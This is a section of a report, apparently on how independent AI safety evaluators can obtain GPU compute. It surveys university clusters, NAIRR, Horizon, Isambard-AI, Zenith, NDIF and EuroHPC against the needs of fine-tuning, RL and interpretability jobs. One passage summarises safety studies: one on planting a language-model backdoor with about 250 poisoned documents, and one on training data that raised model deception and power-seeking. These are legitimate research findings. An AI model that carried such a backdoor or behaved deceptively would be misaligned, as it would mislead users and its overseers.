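These figures are incomplete. Only about 17% of the papers in the MIT-led study gave the number of GPUs used, and only 49% of the 2025 papers in the NLP study gave both the type and the number. Hao and colleagues surveyed 229 first authors and could compare the author's answer with the paper in 140 cases. The author had used more GPUs than the paper listed in 46% of those cases and fewer in 15%. Some of the extra GPUs had run experiments that were not included in the paper.

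Both studies also include papers from companies, and Chen and colleagues found that papers with industry authors reported faster hardware. The typical university group may therefore have less than the reported median.

A GPU count also doesn't show how long the project used the GPUs. The median project in Hao and colleagues' survey lasted 123 days. Four A100s running continuously for that long would provide 11,800 A100-hours, equivalent to about 5,200 H100-hours. Few groups that share GPUs would get that much.

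### What a campus owns

*Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews high-performance computing at more than 50 American institutions. This table includes two of the larger university systems it describes, and a newer one in Utah. The last column converts A100s using the Pythia-1B timings.

| University | GPUs | Status | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
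| Florida | 1,120 A100s | running since 2021 | about 500 |
| Texas A&M | 760 of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 | $45 million investment, under way in 2025 | about 760 |
| Utah | 264 H200s | full operation due in autumn 2026 | about 264 |

*Unlocking AI Research Opportunities with the NSF NAIRR Pilot* (Atkins, Miller and Cuma, 2026) describes the Utah system as 33 machines with eight H200s each. The H200 is an H100 with more memory. Each H200 has 141 GB, so one machine has 1,128 GB, compared with 640 GB for eight H100s. InfiniBand connects each GPU to the network at 400 gigabits per second, which makes the system suitable for jobs that need several machines. The state, the university, a family foundation and two companies share the system's cost of $50 million over five years.

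Most universities have much less. A professor at an American liberal arts college told Khandelwal and colleagues that the college had only four RTX 3090s in a desktop computer and no cluster.

Money for new equipment is also going mainly to departments that already have a lot. Allen and Taufer report that median research spending at US computing departments with PhD programmes rose by about half between 2020 and 2025. In the latest year, spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million, while spending at the 10th and 25th percentiles barely changed. These figures cover all research costs, so they are only a rough guide to hardware spending.

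### How much of a cluster one project gets

If Utah's new system ran nonstop for a year, it would supply 2.3 million GPU-hours. The university's computing centre already has more than 2,000 users and collaborators. If 2,000 of them shared the system equally, each would get about 1,160 GPU-hours a year, or one GPU for about seven weeks. Many of them won't need GPUs, which leaves more for the rest, but the system is also meant for researchers, teachers and businesses elsewhere in the state.

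Australian universities had more GPUs per person in 2024, though mostly older ones. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) reports an average of 355 GPUs per 1,000 active users. Most are A100s, and some universities still use V100s, the previous generation. The most common machines have four GPUs.

Equal shares are rare. According to Shu and colleagues, about 70% of the most research-intensive US universities run "condo" programmes, in which a research group pays for part of the cluster and gets priority on it, and others can use that part when it is idle. Utah offers guest access to about 400 GPUs owned by individual groups, in addition to the 264 H200s. Guests can get a lot of computing this way, but it is risky to plan a two-week training run around GPUs that their owners may reclaim.

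Florida sells a group priority on one GPU for $260 a year, or $1,200 for five years. The one-year price works out to about 3 cents an hour, which is low because the university pays for power, cooling and staff. The group can also use up to nine times its purchased share when GPUs are idle, at a much lower priority. At the one-year rate, priority on 32 A100s would cost $8,320, if the university agreed to sell that many to one group. An evaluator with a partner at such a university could save far more by working through that partner than by negotiating with cloud companies.

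### How fast university computing is growing

Shu and colleagues estimate that computing capacity grew by about 18% a year at US universities from 2020 to 2025, compared with 43% at the national laboratories and 78% in industry. Over five years, those rates would multiply capacity by 2.3 at universities, 6 at the laboratories and 18 in industry. Shu and colleagues attribute the slow growth at universities mainly to limited capital and to replacing equipment only every three to five years.

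The laboratory figure of 43% a year doesn't fit the evidence they give for it. They write that the laboratories' fastest systems doubled in speed roughly every 18 months, which would be 59% a year. They also cite a rise from 0.20 to 1.74 exaflops (10¹⁸ operations per second) between 2020 and 2024, which would be 72% a year. If either is right, the laboratories pulled away from universities faster than a 43% rate would mean.

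The industry figure is hard to compare with the others because Shu and colleagues support it with examples measured in 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, the kind AI uses, but measure the laboratories' systems in 64-bit arithmetic. The same chip is many times faster at 8 bits than at 64, so switching from 64-bit to 8-bit figures can look like growth. The estimates are good evidence that universities are falling behind, but they don't establish the exact rate.

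### Whether compute is what holds researchers back

*Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) analysed responses from more than 500 AI researchers and found more concern about talent and data than about compute. Academic and industry researchers gave similar answers. The exception was researchers who already used a lot of compute, who said they needed more.

The responses came from a survey by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which studies technology policy. It covered people who publish AI research in American companies, universities, non-profits and government. In its own report on the survey, CSET says that respondents gave up on projects more often for lack of data than for lack of compute, and that they would have spent additional funding on talent first. Academics spent less money on compute than industry researchers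 but reported using similar amounts of hardware.

CSET's *Compute Survey 2022* is much larger than the survey by Khandelwal and colleagues, so it should be better evidence of what AI researchers in general thought at the time. But CSET ran it in June and July 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and most respondents probably did not work with models anywhere near the size of today's largest ones.

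How researchers choose projects may also explain part of the result. A group with four GPUs rarely plans an experiment that needs 200. It picks a question it can answer with four, and then what slows it down is finding good people and good data. When asked what limits its work, the group may not think of the experiments it never considered.

Some of the survey's results fit this explanation. *The AI innovation race*, by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, reports that over three quarters of respondents named lack of compute as a reason for revising a project. So researchers seem to scale a project down when they lack compute, and are more likely to drop it when they lack data. Khandelwal and colleagues also found that most of their respondents wanted to run more expensive experiments and would if they had the hardware.

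Researchers also choose projects to suit the data and people they have, yet they still named both as problems, which weakens the explanation. Heavy users may worry about compute because their subject needs more of it. The survey can't separate these possibilities.

An outside evaluator is more like the heavy users than the average respondent. A researcher studying a general question about language models can switch to a smaller model when GPUs run short, but an evaluator asked about a particular trillion-parameter model can't. The concern about talent still applies, since engineers will probably cost more than GPUs for most of the work estimated earlier.

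### GPUs and research output

Hao and colleagues found only a modest link between the number of GPUs a group had and how often other researchers cited its papers. The link was stronger for total computing speed.

The researchers are less consistent on whether compute helps a paper get accepted. The paper's abstract mentions a correlation between compute and citations, while the abstract on the project's web page, *Chasing Compute*, mentions one between compute and acceptance rates instead. The only rejected papers they could examine came from ICLR, a machine-learning conference that publishes its rejections. The 613 rejected or withdrawn papers used somewhat fewer GPUs on average than the accepted ones, but the two groups largely overlapped, so the data only weakly support a claim about acceptance in general.

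When Chen and colleagues controlled for each paper's topic and year, ten times as much GPU capability was associated with a rise of 3.5 percentile points in citations. Adding GPU capability to their statistical model explained only another 0.4% of the variation between papers. In each year from 2020 to 2023, the 20% of papers with the most powerful hardware had 84 to 90% of the reported GPU capability but only 27 to 32% of the citations.

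These results could help a university decide whether to buy GPUs or hire staff. They are less useful to an evaluator, because both studies covered work that researchers managed to do with the hardware they had. An evaluator may need to fine-tune the particular model that a regulator wants tested, which can take far more than the four GPUs that can be enough for an influential paper.

### What independent evaluators have

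METR has published more about its funding than about its hardware. In October 2024, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* announced about $38 million for Canary, a joint project with the research institute RAND to develop and run tests for dangerous capabilities. About $17 million of that was for METR's own work. The Audacious Project, a funding initiative that brings donors together, gave METR its first large institutional grant.

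Impala's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*, a profile on a site that compiles data about non-profits, puts METR's operating budget at around $8.2 million in 2025. The figure is second-hand, so it is only a rough guide. At the $25,000 per person per month assumed for engineers, the whole budget would pay for about 27 people and no compute. A tenth of the budget would rent about 273,000 H100-hours a year at $3 each. That would be enough for several of the larger RL runs estimated earlier, but the same money would pay for two or three engineers.

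METR's budget doesn't include the free tokens it gets from AI companies. On its About METR page, the organisation lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners and says they have provided access and tokens for its evaluations, research and engineering. One run of 10 billion tokens on GPT-6 Astra would cost a paying customer about $46,000 with caching, so METR may be able to run much larger evaluations than its budget would cover, as long as the companies keep supplying tokens. But tokens alone don't let METR fine-tune a model or read the model's activations.

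The UK AI Security Institute's experiments give some idea of what it can spend. It led a study of token budgets that included 23,880 attempts. In other tests, the average cost per attempt ranged from about $2 on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard to $10 in the institute's own hacking tests. At those rates, the study would have cost about $48,000 to $240,000. The true figure could be outside that range because the study's tasks and token limits were different.

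OpenAI hasn't said how much compute it will give Apollo Research, so outsiders can't tell whether Apollo could use it to run, for example, a large RL experiment as well as its planned tests.

### Donated money and donated compute

Some donors now fund compute separately from staff. Epoch AI's *Support Us* page lists a $600,000 grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in July 2026 for a compute budget. With that money, Epoch could rent 200,000 H100-hours or pay for about 13 runs of 10 billion tokens each on Astra with caching. In October, Coefficient Giving added $22.7 million in general support, which Epoch can divide between staff and compute.

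A grant like this is more flexible than free access from a developer, because the evaluator can choose which models to test and which company to pay. By contrast, OpenAI gave MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, access to ChatGPT Pro and its coding tool Codex in March 2026. MATS's *Financial Transparency* page values the gift at $120,000. Researchers can use these tools to write code and analyse results, but the gift doesn't let them rent GPUs or study another company's model.

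Technology companies also give computing time to researchers directly. Shu and colleagues describe two programmes:

- Google lets academic and non-profit researchers use a shared pool of more than 1,000 of its own AI chips, called TPUs, free of charge. They must share their findings openly. Even if the pool consisted entirely of the fourth-generation chips, 1,000 of them would have the combined peak speed of only about 275 H100s.
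- Amazon announced a research cluster in late 2024 with 40,000 of its Trainium chips for university laboratories and other researchers. This is far larger than any of the university systems above, though many groups would have to share it.

Google's condition could be a problem for an evaluator who discovers a dangerous capability and doesn't want to publish the details. Both companies' chips also need compatible software, and most open tools for training and interpreting models were written for Nvidia GPUs. A small team could easily spend more on engineers to adapt its code than it saves on computing.

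## What public compute programmes offer: NAIRR, Isambard-AI and others

Some governments give researchers free time on supercomputers. The United States does this through the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), and the United Kingdom through its AI Research Resource (AIRR), whose largest machine is Isambard-AI in Bristol. The biggest awards are a million GPU-hours or more, which would cost at least $3 million to rent. But a first-time academic applicant in the UK can usually get only 10,000 GPU-hours. The largest UK awards are for priority sciences, which don't include AI safety.

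A machine's size is a poor guide to how much of it one evaluator can use, because thousands of other researchers share it, so the table lists capacity and awards separately. Some NAIRR projects run on Horizon, a new supercomputer in Texas, which also has its own application process.

| | NAIRR's federal systems | Horizon | Isambard-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total capacity in H100s | about 1,760 in January 2026 | about 10,000 | 5,448 |
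| Share open to applicants | no fixed share; under 3% of a year's capacity in the first awards | no fixed share | no fixed share; one call offered about 4% of a year's capacity |
| Largest award | no set limit | 1 million GPU-hours over six months | 1.4 million GPU-hours over 6 or 12 months |
| Wait | up to about four months, or two weeks for a small trial | a few months; two application rounds a year planned | about one month for the smallest award |
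| Does safety evaluation qualify? | yes | yes, if it needs a very large machine | probably for small awards; doubtful for large ones |

### Where the figure of 5,000 H100s comes from

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched NAIRR as a pilot in January 2024. NAIRR matches researchers with time on existing supercomputers at universities, national laboratories and companies instead of building its own.

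People still cite an estimate of the NAIRR pilot's size that CSET made in 2024. CSET added up the peak 16-bit speeds of six government-funded resources and got 3.77 exaFLOPS, or 3.77 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, which it equated to about 5,000 H100s. It apparently used the rating of a slower version of the chip. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the peak speed used in the estimates here, the total is about 3,800 H100s.

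These machines had many other users, so CSET also worked out how much time NAIRR had awarded to AI projects. The awards came to about 3.3 million hours, some in GPU-hours and some in node-hours. A node is one machine within a supercomputer and often holds several GPUs, so the raw total is hard to interpret. CSET converted each award into FLOP:

work awarded = peak speed of the system × seconds awarded ÷ number of GPUs or nodes in the system

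It left out 750,000 hours that NAIRR hadn't tied to a particular system. The rest came to 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, as much as one H100 could do in about 890,000 hours at peak speed. The six resources together could do that much work in just under ten days.

In its first few months, NAIRR gave AI projects less than 3% of the machines' annual capacity. Later awards raised the total, but applicants always had far fewer than 5,000 H100s to share.

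The estimate also went out of date quickly. Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, supplied 87.5% of the capacity, and CSET noted that it was due to retire in October 2024. Most evaluators couldn't have used Summit, because it was open only to projects that needed at least a fifth of the machine. Without it, the capacity was 0.47 exaFLOPS, equivalent to about 470 H100s.

In 2026 Granted AI, a site that lists grants, still gave NAIRR's capacity as the old total of 3.77 exaFLOPS. NSF also still lists time on Summit among the contributions to NAIRR.

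### What NAIRR can draw on now

*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, a January 2026 presentation by Dahan, Michael and colleagues, is a better source. It lists the following GPUs on federally supported systems, which do not include Summit.

| Type of GPU | Systems | Total |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or equivalent | Vista (608), DeltaAI (456), Expanse AI (136), Bridges-2 (80), Anvil AI (80) | 1,360 |
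| A100 | Delta (400), Jetstream2 (360), Anvil (64), Lonestar6 (48), PATh (at least 32) | at least 904 |
| Older or smaller types | 472 V100s, 400 A40s, 360 RTX 5000s | 1,232 |

If an A100 counts as a little less than half an H100, the GPUs in the first two rows are equivalent to about 1,760 H100s. Vista, the largest system, accounts for about a third of that total.

The figures appear to cover whole systems, which NAIRR users share with researchers from other programmes. One of those programmes, NSF's ACCESS, allocates time on some of the same machines and doesn't require applicants to have research funding already. An evaluator at an American university could apply to both NAIRR and ACCESS.

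Companies have pledged computing time as well. These contributions matter most for the work estimated here:

- The cloud company Voltage Park pledged one million H100-hours, as NSF announced. That is slightly more than all the time CSET could convert in 2024.
- Nvidia pledged $24 million of computing on DGX Cloud, its rental service. AIwire (2024) reported that this was for projects that could use a dedicated cluster of 32 nodes for weeks or months. With eight GPUs per node, four weeks would come to about 172,000 GPU-hours.
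- Microsoft pledged $20 million in credits for its cloud service, Azure, including access to OpenAI's models.
- OpenAI pledged up to $1 million in credits for research on AI safety, evaluations and the effects of AI on society. If one project got all of it, it would pay for 21 runs of 10 billion tokens on GPT-6 Astra, with caching.

Not all of this is available at once. In January 2026, Voltage Park and Microsoft were open to applicants, but Dahan and colleagues listed Nvidia's DGX Cloud, Amazon and Google as "on pause". The DGX Cloud offer may have resumed since then. Granted AI's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* describes it as at least four DGX nodes for at least a month, which would supply about 23,000 GPU-hours in 30 days.

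### Applying to NAIRR

Safety evaluation qualifies for NAIRR support. NAIRR's first research priority includes improving "AI interpretability, security and trust", and Dahan and colleagues cite testing existing models for capabilities, security and trust as an example of a suitable project. The *NAIRR Program* page of ALCF, the computing centre at Argonne National Laboratory, explicitly names AI safety.

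An applicant writes a proposal of up to three pages, including a calculation of the hours and storage the project needs. At least two reviewers read it, and a committee then matches the successful projects to machines. Applicants hear within three months, though many may hear sooner. According to NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a request that arrives by the 15th of a month typically gets a decision by the end of the next month. Getting set up on the machine takes another one to three weeks.

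A start-up project gets a decision much faster, within two weeks. It gives a team up to three months on one machine to install its software and measure how long its jobs take. Reviewers of full proposals look for teams that have already worked at a similar scale, so most newcomers should probably begin with a start-up project.

NAIRR sets no upper limit on requests, but the committee can reduce them. Granted AI puts the value of an award at roughly $30,000 to $500,000, which would buy 10,000 to 167,000 H100-hours at $3 an hour. The dollar range is second-hand and includes cloud credits, so it is only rough.

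All users must work through an eligible organisation in the United States and finish their projects within 12 months. Universities and non-profits of any size can apply, and companies sometimes can. Projects must also make their results openly available, as Google requires for its free chips. This may not suit an evaluator who finds that a model has a dangerous ability.

### The new operations centre

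In September 2026, NSF announced a permanent NAIRR Operations Center, with $35 million over five years. The San Diego Supercomputer Center runs it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC). *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that NAIRR had by then connected about 900 research teams and educators with AI resources.

The centre apparently won't buy any compute. Bruch and NSF both describe its work as coordinating the organisations that supply resources, building a single website for applications, training and supporting users, and moving parts of the pilot into the permanent programme. Even if the centre spent its entire budget of $7 million a year on renting GPUs, it could pay for only about 270 H100s running continuously.

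A single application system and better support could still save evaluators time by reducing the work of moving between machines. More capacity has to come from elsewhere. NSF has a separate programme for state and regional AI hubs, but the largest addition so far is Horizon.

### Horizon

Horizon is TACC's newest supercomputer. TACC's *Opening The Future of Science* (2026) reported in July that Horizon's 4,000 Blackwell GPUs were in operation. Blackwell is the generation of Nvidia chips after the H100. Each of these GPUs has about two and a half times an H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, so Horizon is equivalent to about 10,000 H100s, several times as many as all the federal systems in the January list.

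TACC's *LCCF Allocations* lists awards of 125,000 to 500,000 node-hours per project for the first six months. Each node has two GPUs, so this is 250,000 to 1 million GPU-hours. The largest award would keep about 230 GPUs running for the whole period and, by peak speed, is equivalent to 2.5 million H100-hours.

TACC says that 500,000 node-hours is nearly 5% of the machine's annual capacity, which implies a little over 10 million node-hours a year. But 2,000 GPU nodes running all year would supply 17.5 million. The difference may be due to maintenance and time TACC has set aside for other users.

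It expects most requests to be much smaller than the maximum. Reviewers grant as much as they can of what the best proposals request and cut the others significantly. The minimum of 250,000 GPU-hours could also exclude evaluators, because few of them need that much time on such fast chips within six months. TACC plans to offer small start-up awards later.

Any US researcher whose results will be public can apply, including staff of independent research laboratories. To succeed, however, applicants need existing research funding that has passed peer review, which an evaluator funded by donations may not have. Applications for the first round were open from 15 April to 15 June 2026, with access from the summer, and TACC expects to hold two rounds a year.

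Researchers can also get time on Horizon through NAIRR, but a project leader can't hold awards through both programmes. According to Granted AI, a partnership scheme within NAIRR gives selected teams thousands of GPUs at once. TACC's *NSF Leadership-Class Computing Facility* describes the facility that runs Horizon as a key part of the future NAIRR, so NAIRR's share of Horizon may grow.

### Isambard-AI

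Isambard-AI cost £225 million and opened fully in July 2025. It has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each combining a CPU with a GPU of the same generation as the H100. If the GPUs ran nonstop, they would supply 47.7 million GPU-hours a year. Isambard-AI still had the same number of chips in April 2026, according to the technology minister's answer to a parliamentary question (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

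Isambard-AI has a peak speed of about 5.4 exaFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic, the precision CSET uses in its estimate for all of NAIRR. *Isambard-AI* (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024) gives the advertised speed of over 21 exaFLOPS, which is more than five times CSET's estimate, but that speed is for 8-bit arithmetic, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

The University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer* describes Isambard-AI nodes with four chips and about 864 GB of memory each, or 216 GB per chip. Only 96 GB of each chip's memory is fast GPU memory, and the other 120 GB is slower CPU memory. The reference model's 2,000 GB of weights would fill the GPU memory of 21 chips, so it would need six nodes.

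All the machine's users share nearly 25 PB of storage. This is enough for several projects to each store one layer's activations from the reference model for 40 billion tokens (570 TB per project), but not for even one project to store all 60 layers' activations (34 PB).

### How much an applicant in the UK can get

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's research funder, awards time on Isambard-AI and on AIRR's machine at Cambridge. There are several routes:

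| Route | GPU-hours | Time to use them | Intended for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | up to 10,000 | 3 months | first-time users and tests of new methods |
| Rapid Access | up to 20,000 | 3 months | small and medium-sized companies developing AI products |
| Innovator | 50,000–150,000 | 6 months | larger teams; closed in January 2026 |
| AI open access | 50,000–1.4 million | 6 or 12 months | research in the government's priority sciences |

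Gateway is the easiest route for an evaluator. According to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, a member of staff reviews each application, and successful applicants should have access about a month after applying. UKRI sorts applications into three tiers and draws lots within the top two when there isn't enough computing time for everyone. In the top tier, people who haven't used AIRR before get priority. A project that has used over 90% of its hours can ask once for another 50%.

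The 10,000 GPU-hours would keep fewer than five chips busy for three months, but a team can use them on six nodes in 17 days. This makes Gateway more useful for large models than owning a few GPUs, because the team can have enough memory for a short job without paying for it the rest of the time.

The award includes no money for staff. Non-academic organisations must also cover part of the project's cost. For small organisations doing feasibility studies or industrial research, the compute can be at most 70% of that cost. If UKRI valued 10,000 hours at $30,000, a small non-profit would need about $13,000 of other eligible costs. That is about half a month of one engineer's time at the rate assumed earlier, so the rule shouldn't stop a serious project.

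Rapid Access offers twice as much compute but is a poor fit for outside evaluators. According to the government guide *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, it is open only to companies doing early work on products they intend to sell.

UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers* gave the Innovator route 2 million GPU-hours, only about 4% of Isambard-AI's annual capacity. That would be enough for about 40 projects of 50,000 hours each, or 13 of 150,000. UKRI also expected applicants to have used a smaller award first. Those who hadn't would get only part of their hours until they had shown that their plan worked, for example by using 10,000 GPU-hours in the first month.

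The largest awards are now in the open-access call. Its maximum of 1.4 million GPU-hours is about 3% of Isambard-AI's annual capacity and would keep 160 GPUs running for a year. Each applicant reviews up to five proposals from other applicants, and UKRI again uses a partial lottery. UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity* also warns that the government can pause a project for urgent national work. An evaluator with a deadline, such as the release of a new model, would have to plan for a possible pause.

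Competition for compute is strong in all of these programmes. In its first year, Isambard-AI had around 1,000 projects and over 4,000 users, and every call received more requests than it could meet, according to the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*. An equal split of the whole year would have given each project about 48,000 GPU-hours, but some had far more, including a group building language models for Welsh, Irish and other British languages that had used over half a million.

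The public calls also don't allocate all of the machine's capacity. The government's £500 million Sovereign AI fund gives dedicated access to the companies it supports, and one of them, the medical AI company Prima Mente, got a million GPU-hours.

### Whether safety evaluation qualifies in the UK

Evaluation research probably qualifies for Gateway. UKRI's open-ended list of suitable topics includes making AI systems resistant to adversarial attacks, able to explain their decisions, and less biased. Applicants must explain what is new in their use of AI and how the work supports government priorities, which include safer streets, defence and digital technology. A study of how well fine-tuning brings out a model's hacking abilities could meet those conditions.

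The open-access call is more difficult for outside evaluators. Its six priorities are AI for scientific discovery, engineering biology, fusion energy, materials science, medical research and quantum technology. The call doesn't mention AI safety, and reviewers judge proposals partly on how well they fit the priorities.

Outside evaluators might qualify under UKRI's description of AI for scientific discovery, which includes "development of novel algorithms and software tools". A team developing a better way to train sparse dictionaries could reasonably apply under that heading. A team testing whether one particular model was dangerous would have a weaker case, because the result would be a finding about a product. That team might do better if it presented the project as developing a new testing method, with the model as an example.

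NAIRR, in the United States, lists interpretability and security among its aims, but the UK's largest public call does not, so applicants must work out how to fit such research into it. However, the UK has a government body for this work, which uses the same machine.

### What the AI Security Institute runs on Isambard-AI

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, was one of Isambard-AI's intended users from the start. *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC* (2024), a paper on the machine's security, explains that Isambard-AI has to support the institute's mission as well as academic research. The machine therefore has to meet requirements from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and, for some uses, the government's rules for classified information.

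The University of Bristol, which operates the machine, describes two projects that involved AISI:

- AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute studied how many malicious documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model during its original training. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a particular phrase sets off. About 250 documents were enough across a wide range of model sizes, although people had assumed that larger models would need more.
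- Geodesic Research worked with AISI to find out whether stories about bad AI make a model behave badly. The team trained models from scratch on text that included invented news, research articles and fiction about AI. Stories with bad role models led to more deception and power-seeking, and stories with good ones had the opposite effect. When only 0.1% of the training text was positive stories, the effect was already strong.

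Both are safety experiments that need control over a model's original training. An evaluator without a large machine couldn't run them, and couldn't answer the same questions by testing finished models through an API. OpenAI has already used Geodesic's data from the second in its own experiments.

But neither project involved testing a company's finished model or fine-tuning a trillion-parameter one. So they aren't evidence that AISI evaluates the leading closed models on Isambard-AI, which would require the developers to hand over the weights. The university doesn't report GPU-hours for either project, though it does for several others. Some of AISI's work may be confidential, and two published examples aren't enough to establish how much of the machine it uses.

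AISI's position does help outsiders who partner with it. Geodesic, an independent group, worked on Isambard-AI through such a partnership. For a team whose subject doesn't fit the open-access priorities, partnering with AISI may be a better way to get a large amount of compute time than applying alone.

### Zenith and the planned expansion

AIRR's second machine was Dawn in Cambridge, with 1,024 Intel GPUs, until UKRI replaced it with Zenith in the Gateway route on 15 October 2026. The University of Cambridge's *Government funding boost for Cambridge supercomputer* had announced £36 million to raise Cambridge's capacity sixfold by spring 2026, and early users got access to Zenith in August.

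The University of Cambridge's *Zenith Quick Start Guide* lists eight AMD MI355X GPUs per node, each with 288 GiB of memory. That comes to about 2,470 GB per node, more than six times the GPU memory of an Isambard-AI node. A single Zenith node can therefore hold the reference model at two bytes per parameter. It would also have room for the LoRA run estimated earlier, which needs about 2,270 GB, but with little to spare.

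This removes much of the engineering work, since the team no longer has to split the model across several machines. An hour on one of these GPUs also provides more compute than an hour on Isambard-AI, because the GPU's peak speed is about two and a half times an H100's. Gateway offers the same 10,000 GPU-hours on either machine. An evaluator who wants to fine-tune or interpret a very large open model should probably ask for Zenith.

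The main risk is software. Zenith's guide says PyTorch programs written for Nvidia GPUs generally run unchanged, but PyTorch's usual tool for starting jobs works only within one node. Tools with routines written specifically for Nvidia chips would still need adapting.

Zenith's funding comes from both AIRR and the separate National Compute Resource, so AIRR applicants can expect only part of the machine's time. The University of Cambridge's *Zenith* describes it as a machine for scientific research, mainly on health, energy and the environment.

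The government plans to make AIRR at least 20 times larger by 2030, and the University of Bristol's *How we built the UK's sovereign AI supercomputing stack* puts the cost at £1 billion. Narayan gives a total of up to £2 billion for public computing over the same period, including a new national supercomputer in Edinburgh. Twenty times Isambard-AI would be about 109,000 H100s. The actual number of chips will be smaller because newer chips are faster. The increase could also look larger than it is if officials measure it in 8-bit or 4-bit arithmetic.

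How much the new capacity helps outside evaluators depends on who gets time on it. If UKRI keeps its present priorities, most of that time will go to science and companies, and a small test of a new model will still have to fit within 10,000 GPU-hours.

### The National Deep Inference Fabric

The programmes above provide GPUs, and users have to load the model themselves. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) instead provides access to large open models that are already running, so researchers can study their internal workings without hosting a copy. Northeastern University developed NDIF with NSF's support.

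The researcher writes a short program using NNsight, a free software library, and marks the points at which it should read or change the model's activations. NDIF's *The Fabric* explains the rest:

1. The researcher tests the program on a small model on an ordinary computer.
2. NNsight sends the same program to NDIF, which runs it on a large model already in memory.
3. The program returns the values the researcher asked for, such as the activations of one layer.

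A task may take only a fraction of a second, so many researchers can use one copy of a model at the same time. On an ordinary supercomputer, each researcher would have to wait for a block of GPUs, load the model and then leave the GPUs idle while thinking about the results.

NDIF is free. Researchers need an account and an affiliation or collaborator in the United States, but they don't have to write a proposal. They can also run simple experiments on its website without programming. NDIF is by far the quickest public option for an evaluator who wants to train a linear probe or check what changing a feature does.

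It runs on H200 and A40 nodes in Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI* describes an earlier plan to use DeltaAI, a newer system at the same centre, and NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* still mentioned DeltaAI in 2026.

The largest model listed in NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* is Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024. It has less than half as many parameters as the reference model but uses all of them for every token, so it needs about eight times as much computation to run. Processing 10,000 examples of 2,000 tokens each would take about 15 GPU-hours, compared with 1.9 for the reference model.

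The method is not limited to older models. Llama's 810 GB fit on one machine with eight H200s, and a trillion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter would need two such machines. NDIF can also load models on request. But keeping a very large model in memory for a few users would occupy GPUs that could serve many people using smaller models.

NDIF is less suitable for training large dictionaries. The smallest plan estimated earlier requires 43 TB of activations from one layer, and sending that much data to the researcher over a shared service would be slow and would delay other users. A team could use probes on NDIF to find the most promising layer, then apply to NAIRR or AIRR for compute time to train a dictionary on that layer.

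### European systems

The European Union's public supercomputers are larger than Britain's. JUPITER, at Jülich in Germany, has about 24,000 GH200 chips, more than four times as many as Isambard-AI. EuroHPC, a partnership between the EU and national governments, shares JUPITER's computing time with the German centre that runs the machine. Other EuroHPC machines include LUMI in Finland, which uses AMD GPUs, and Leonardo in Italy, which uses chips similar to the A100.

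In 2025, EuroHPC offered start-ups and small companies up to 50,000 GPU-hours through a fast application route, and more through a slower one. Scientists applied through separate calls. An independent evaluator that was neither a company nor part of a publicly funded research project would probably have needed a university partner.

Switzerland's Alps supercomputer, at the national supercomputing centre in Lugano, has more than 10,000 GH200 chips. Swiss universities used it to train Apertus, an open language model with 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, this takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 5.8 million GPU-hours at the training speed assumed here. That is four times the largest award in the UK's open-access call, but the compute went to a national project involving several institutions.

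## Comparing the needs with the holdings

Most of the jobs estimated above fit within some public award. The main exception is training large dictionaries for every layer, which takes about twice the compute of the largest UK award. None can be run on a typical academic project's compute, usually because the GPUs don't have enough memory.

The comparison uses these limits:

- A typical academic project has four A100s with 320 GB of memory. They supply about 300 H100-hours a week, or at most 5,200 over a project of median length.
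- A Gateway award is 10,000 GPU-hours within three months.
- The largest open-access award is 1.4 million GPU-hours, and the smallest is 50,000.
- A NAIRR award is worth roughly 10,000 to 167,000 H100-hours. NAIRR has no fixed limit, so a "no" in that column means only that the job is larger than usual.

| Job on the reference model | GPU-hours | Memory needed at once | Academic project | Gateway | Largest open-access award | NAIRR |
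|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning with LoRA, 15 runs | 280 | 2.3 TB | enough hours, too little memory | yes | yes, but below the minimum | yes |
| One RL run of 1,000 steps | 12,800 | 2.3 TB or more | no | 28% over | yes, but below the minimum | yes |
| RL campaign costing $1 million | 333,000 | 2.3 TB with LoRA, 16 TB without | no | no | yes | no |
| Dictionary for one layer, 16 million features | 55,000 | 7.9 TB | no | no | yes | yes |
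| The same for all 60 layers | 3.1 million | 7.9 TB for each dictionary | no | no | 2.2 times the limit | no |
| All 60 layers with sparse kernels | 514,000 | 7.9 TB for each dictionary | no | no | yes | no |
| Evaluation campaign, five versions and two prompts | 55,600 | 2 TB or more | no | no | yes | yes |

A "yes" refers only to the amount of compute. The project must also fit the programme, and the UK's open-access priorities don't include safety evaluation.

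### Where GPU-hours alone are misleading

Four A100s can't run the supervised fine-tuning because it needs seven times as much memory as they have, although they could supply the 280 GPU-hours in less than a week. A team with a Gateway award could use seven Isambard-AI nodes, which have enough memory, and finish in about ten hours, using less than 3% of its award.

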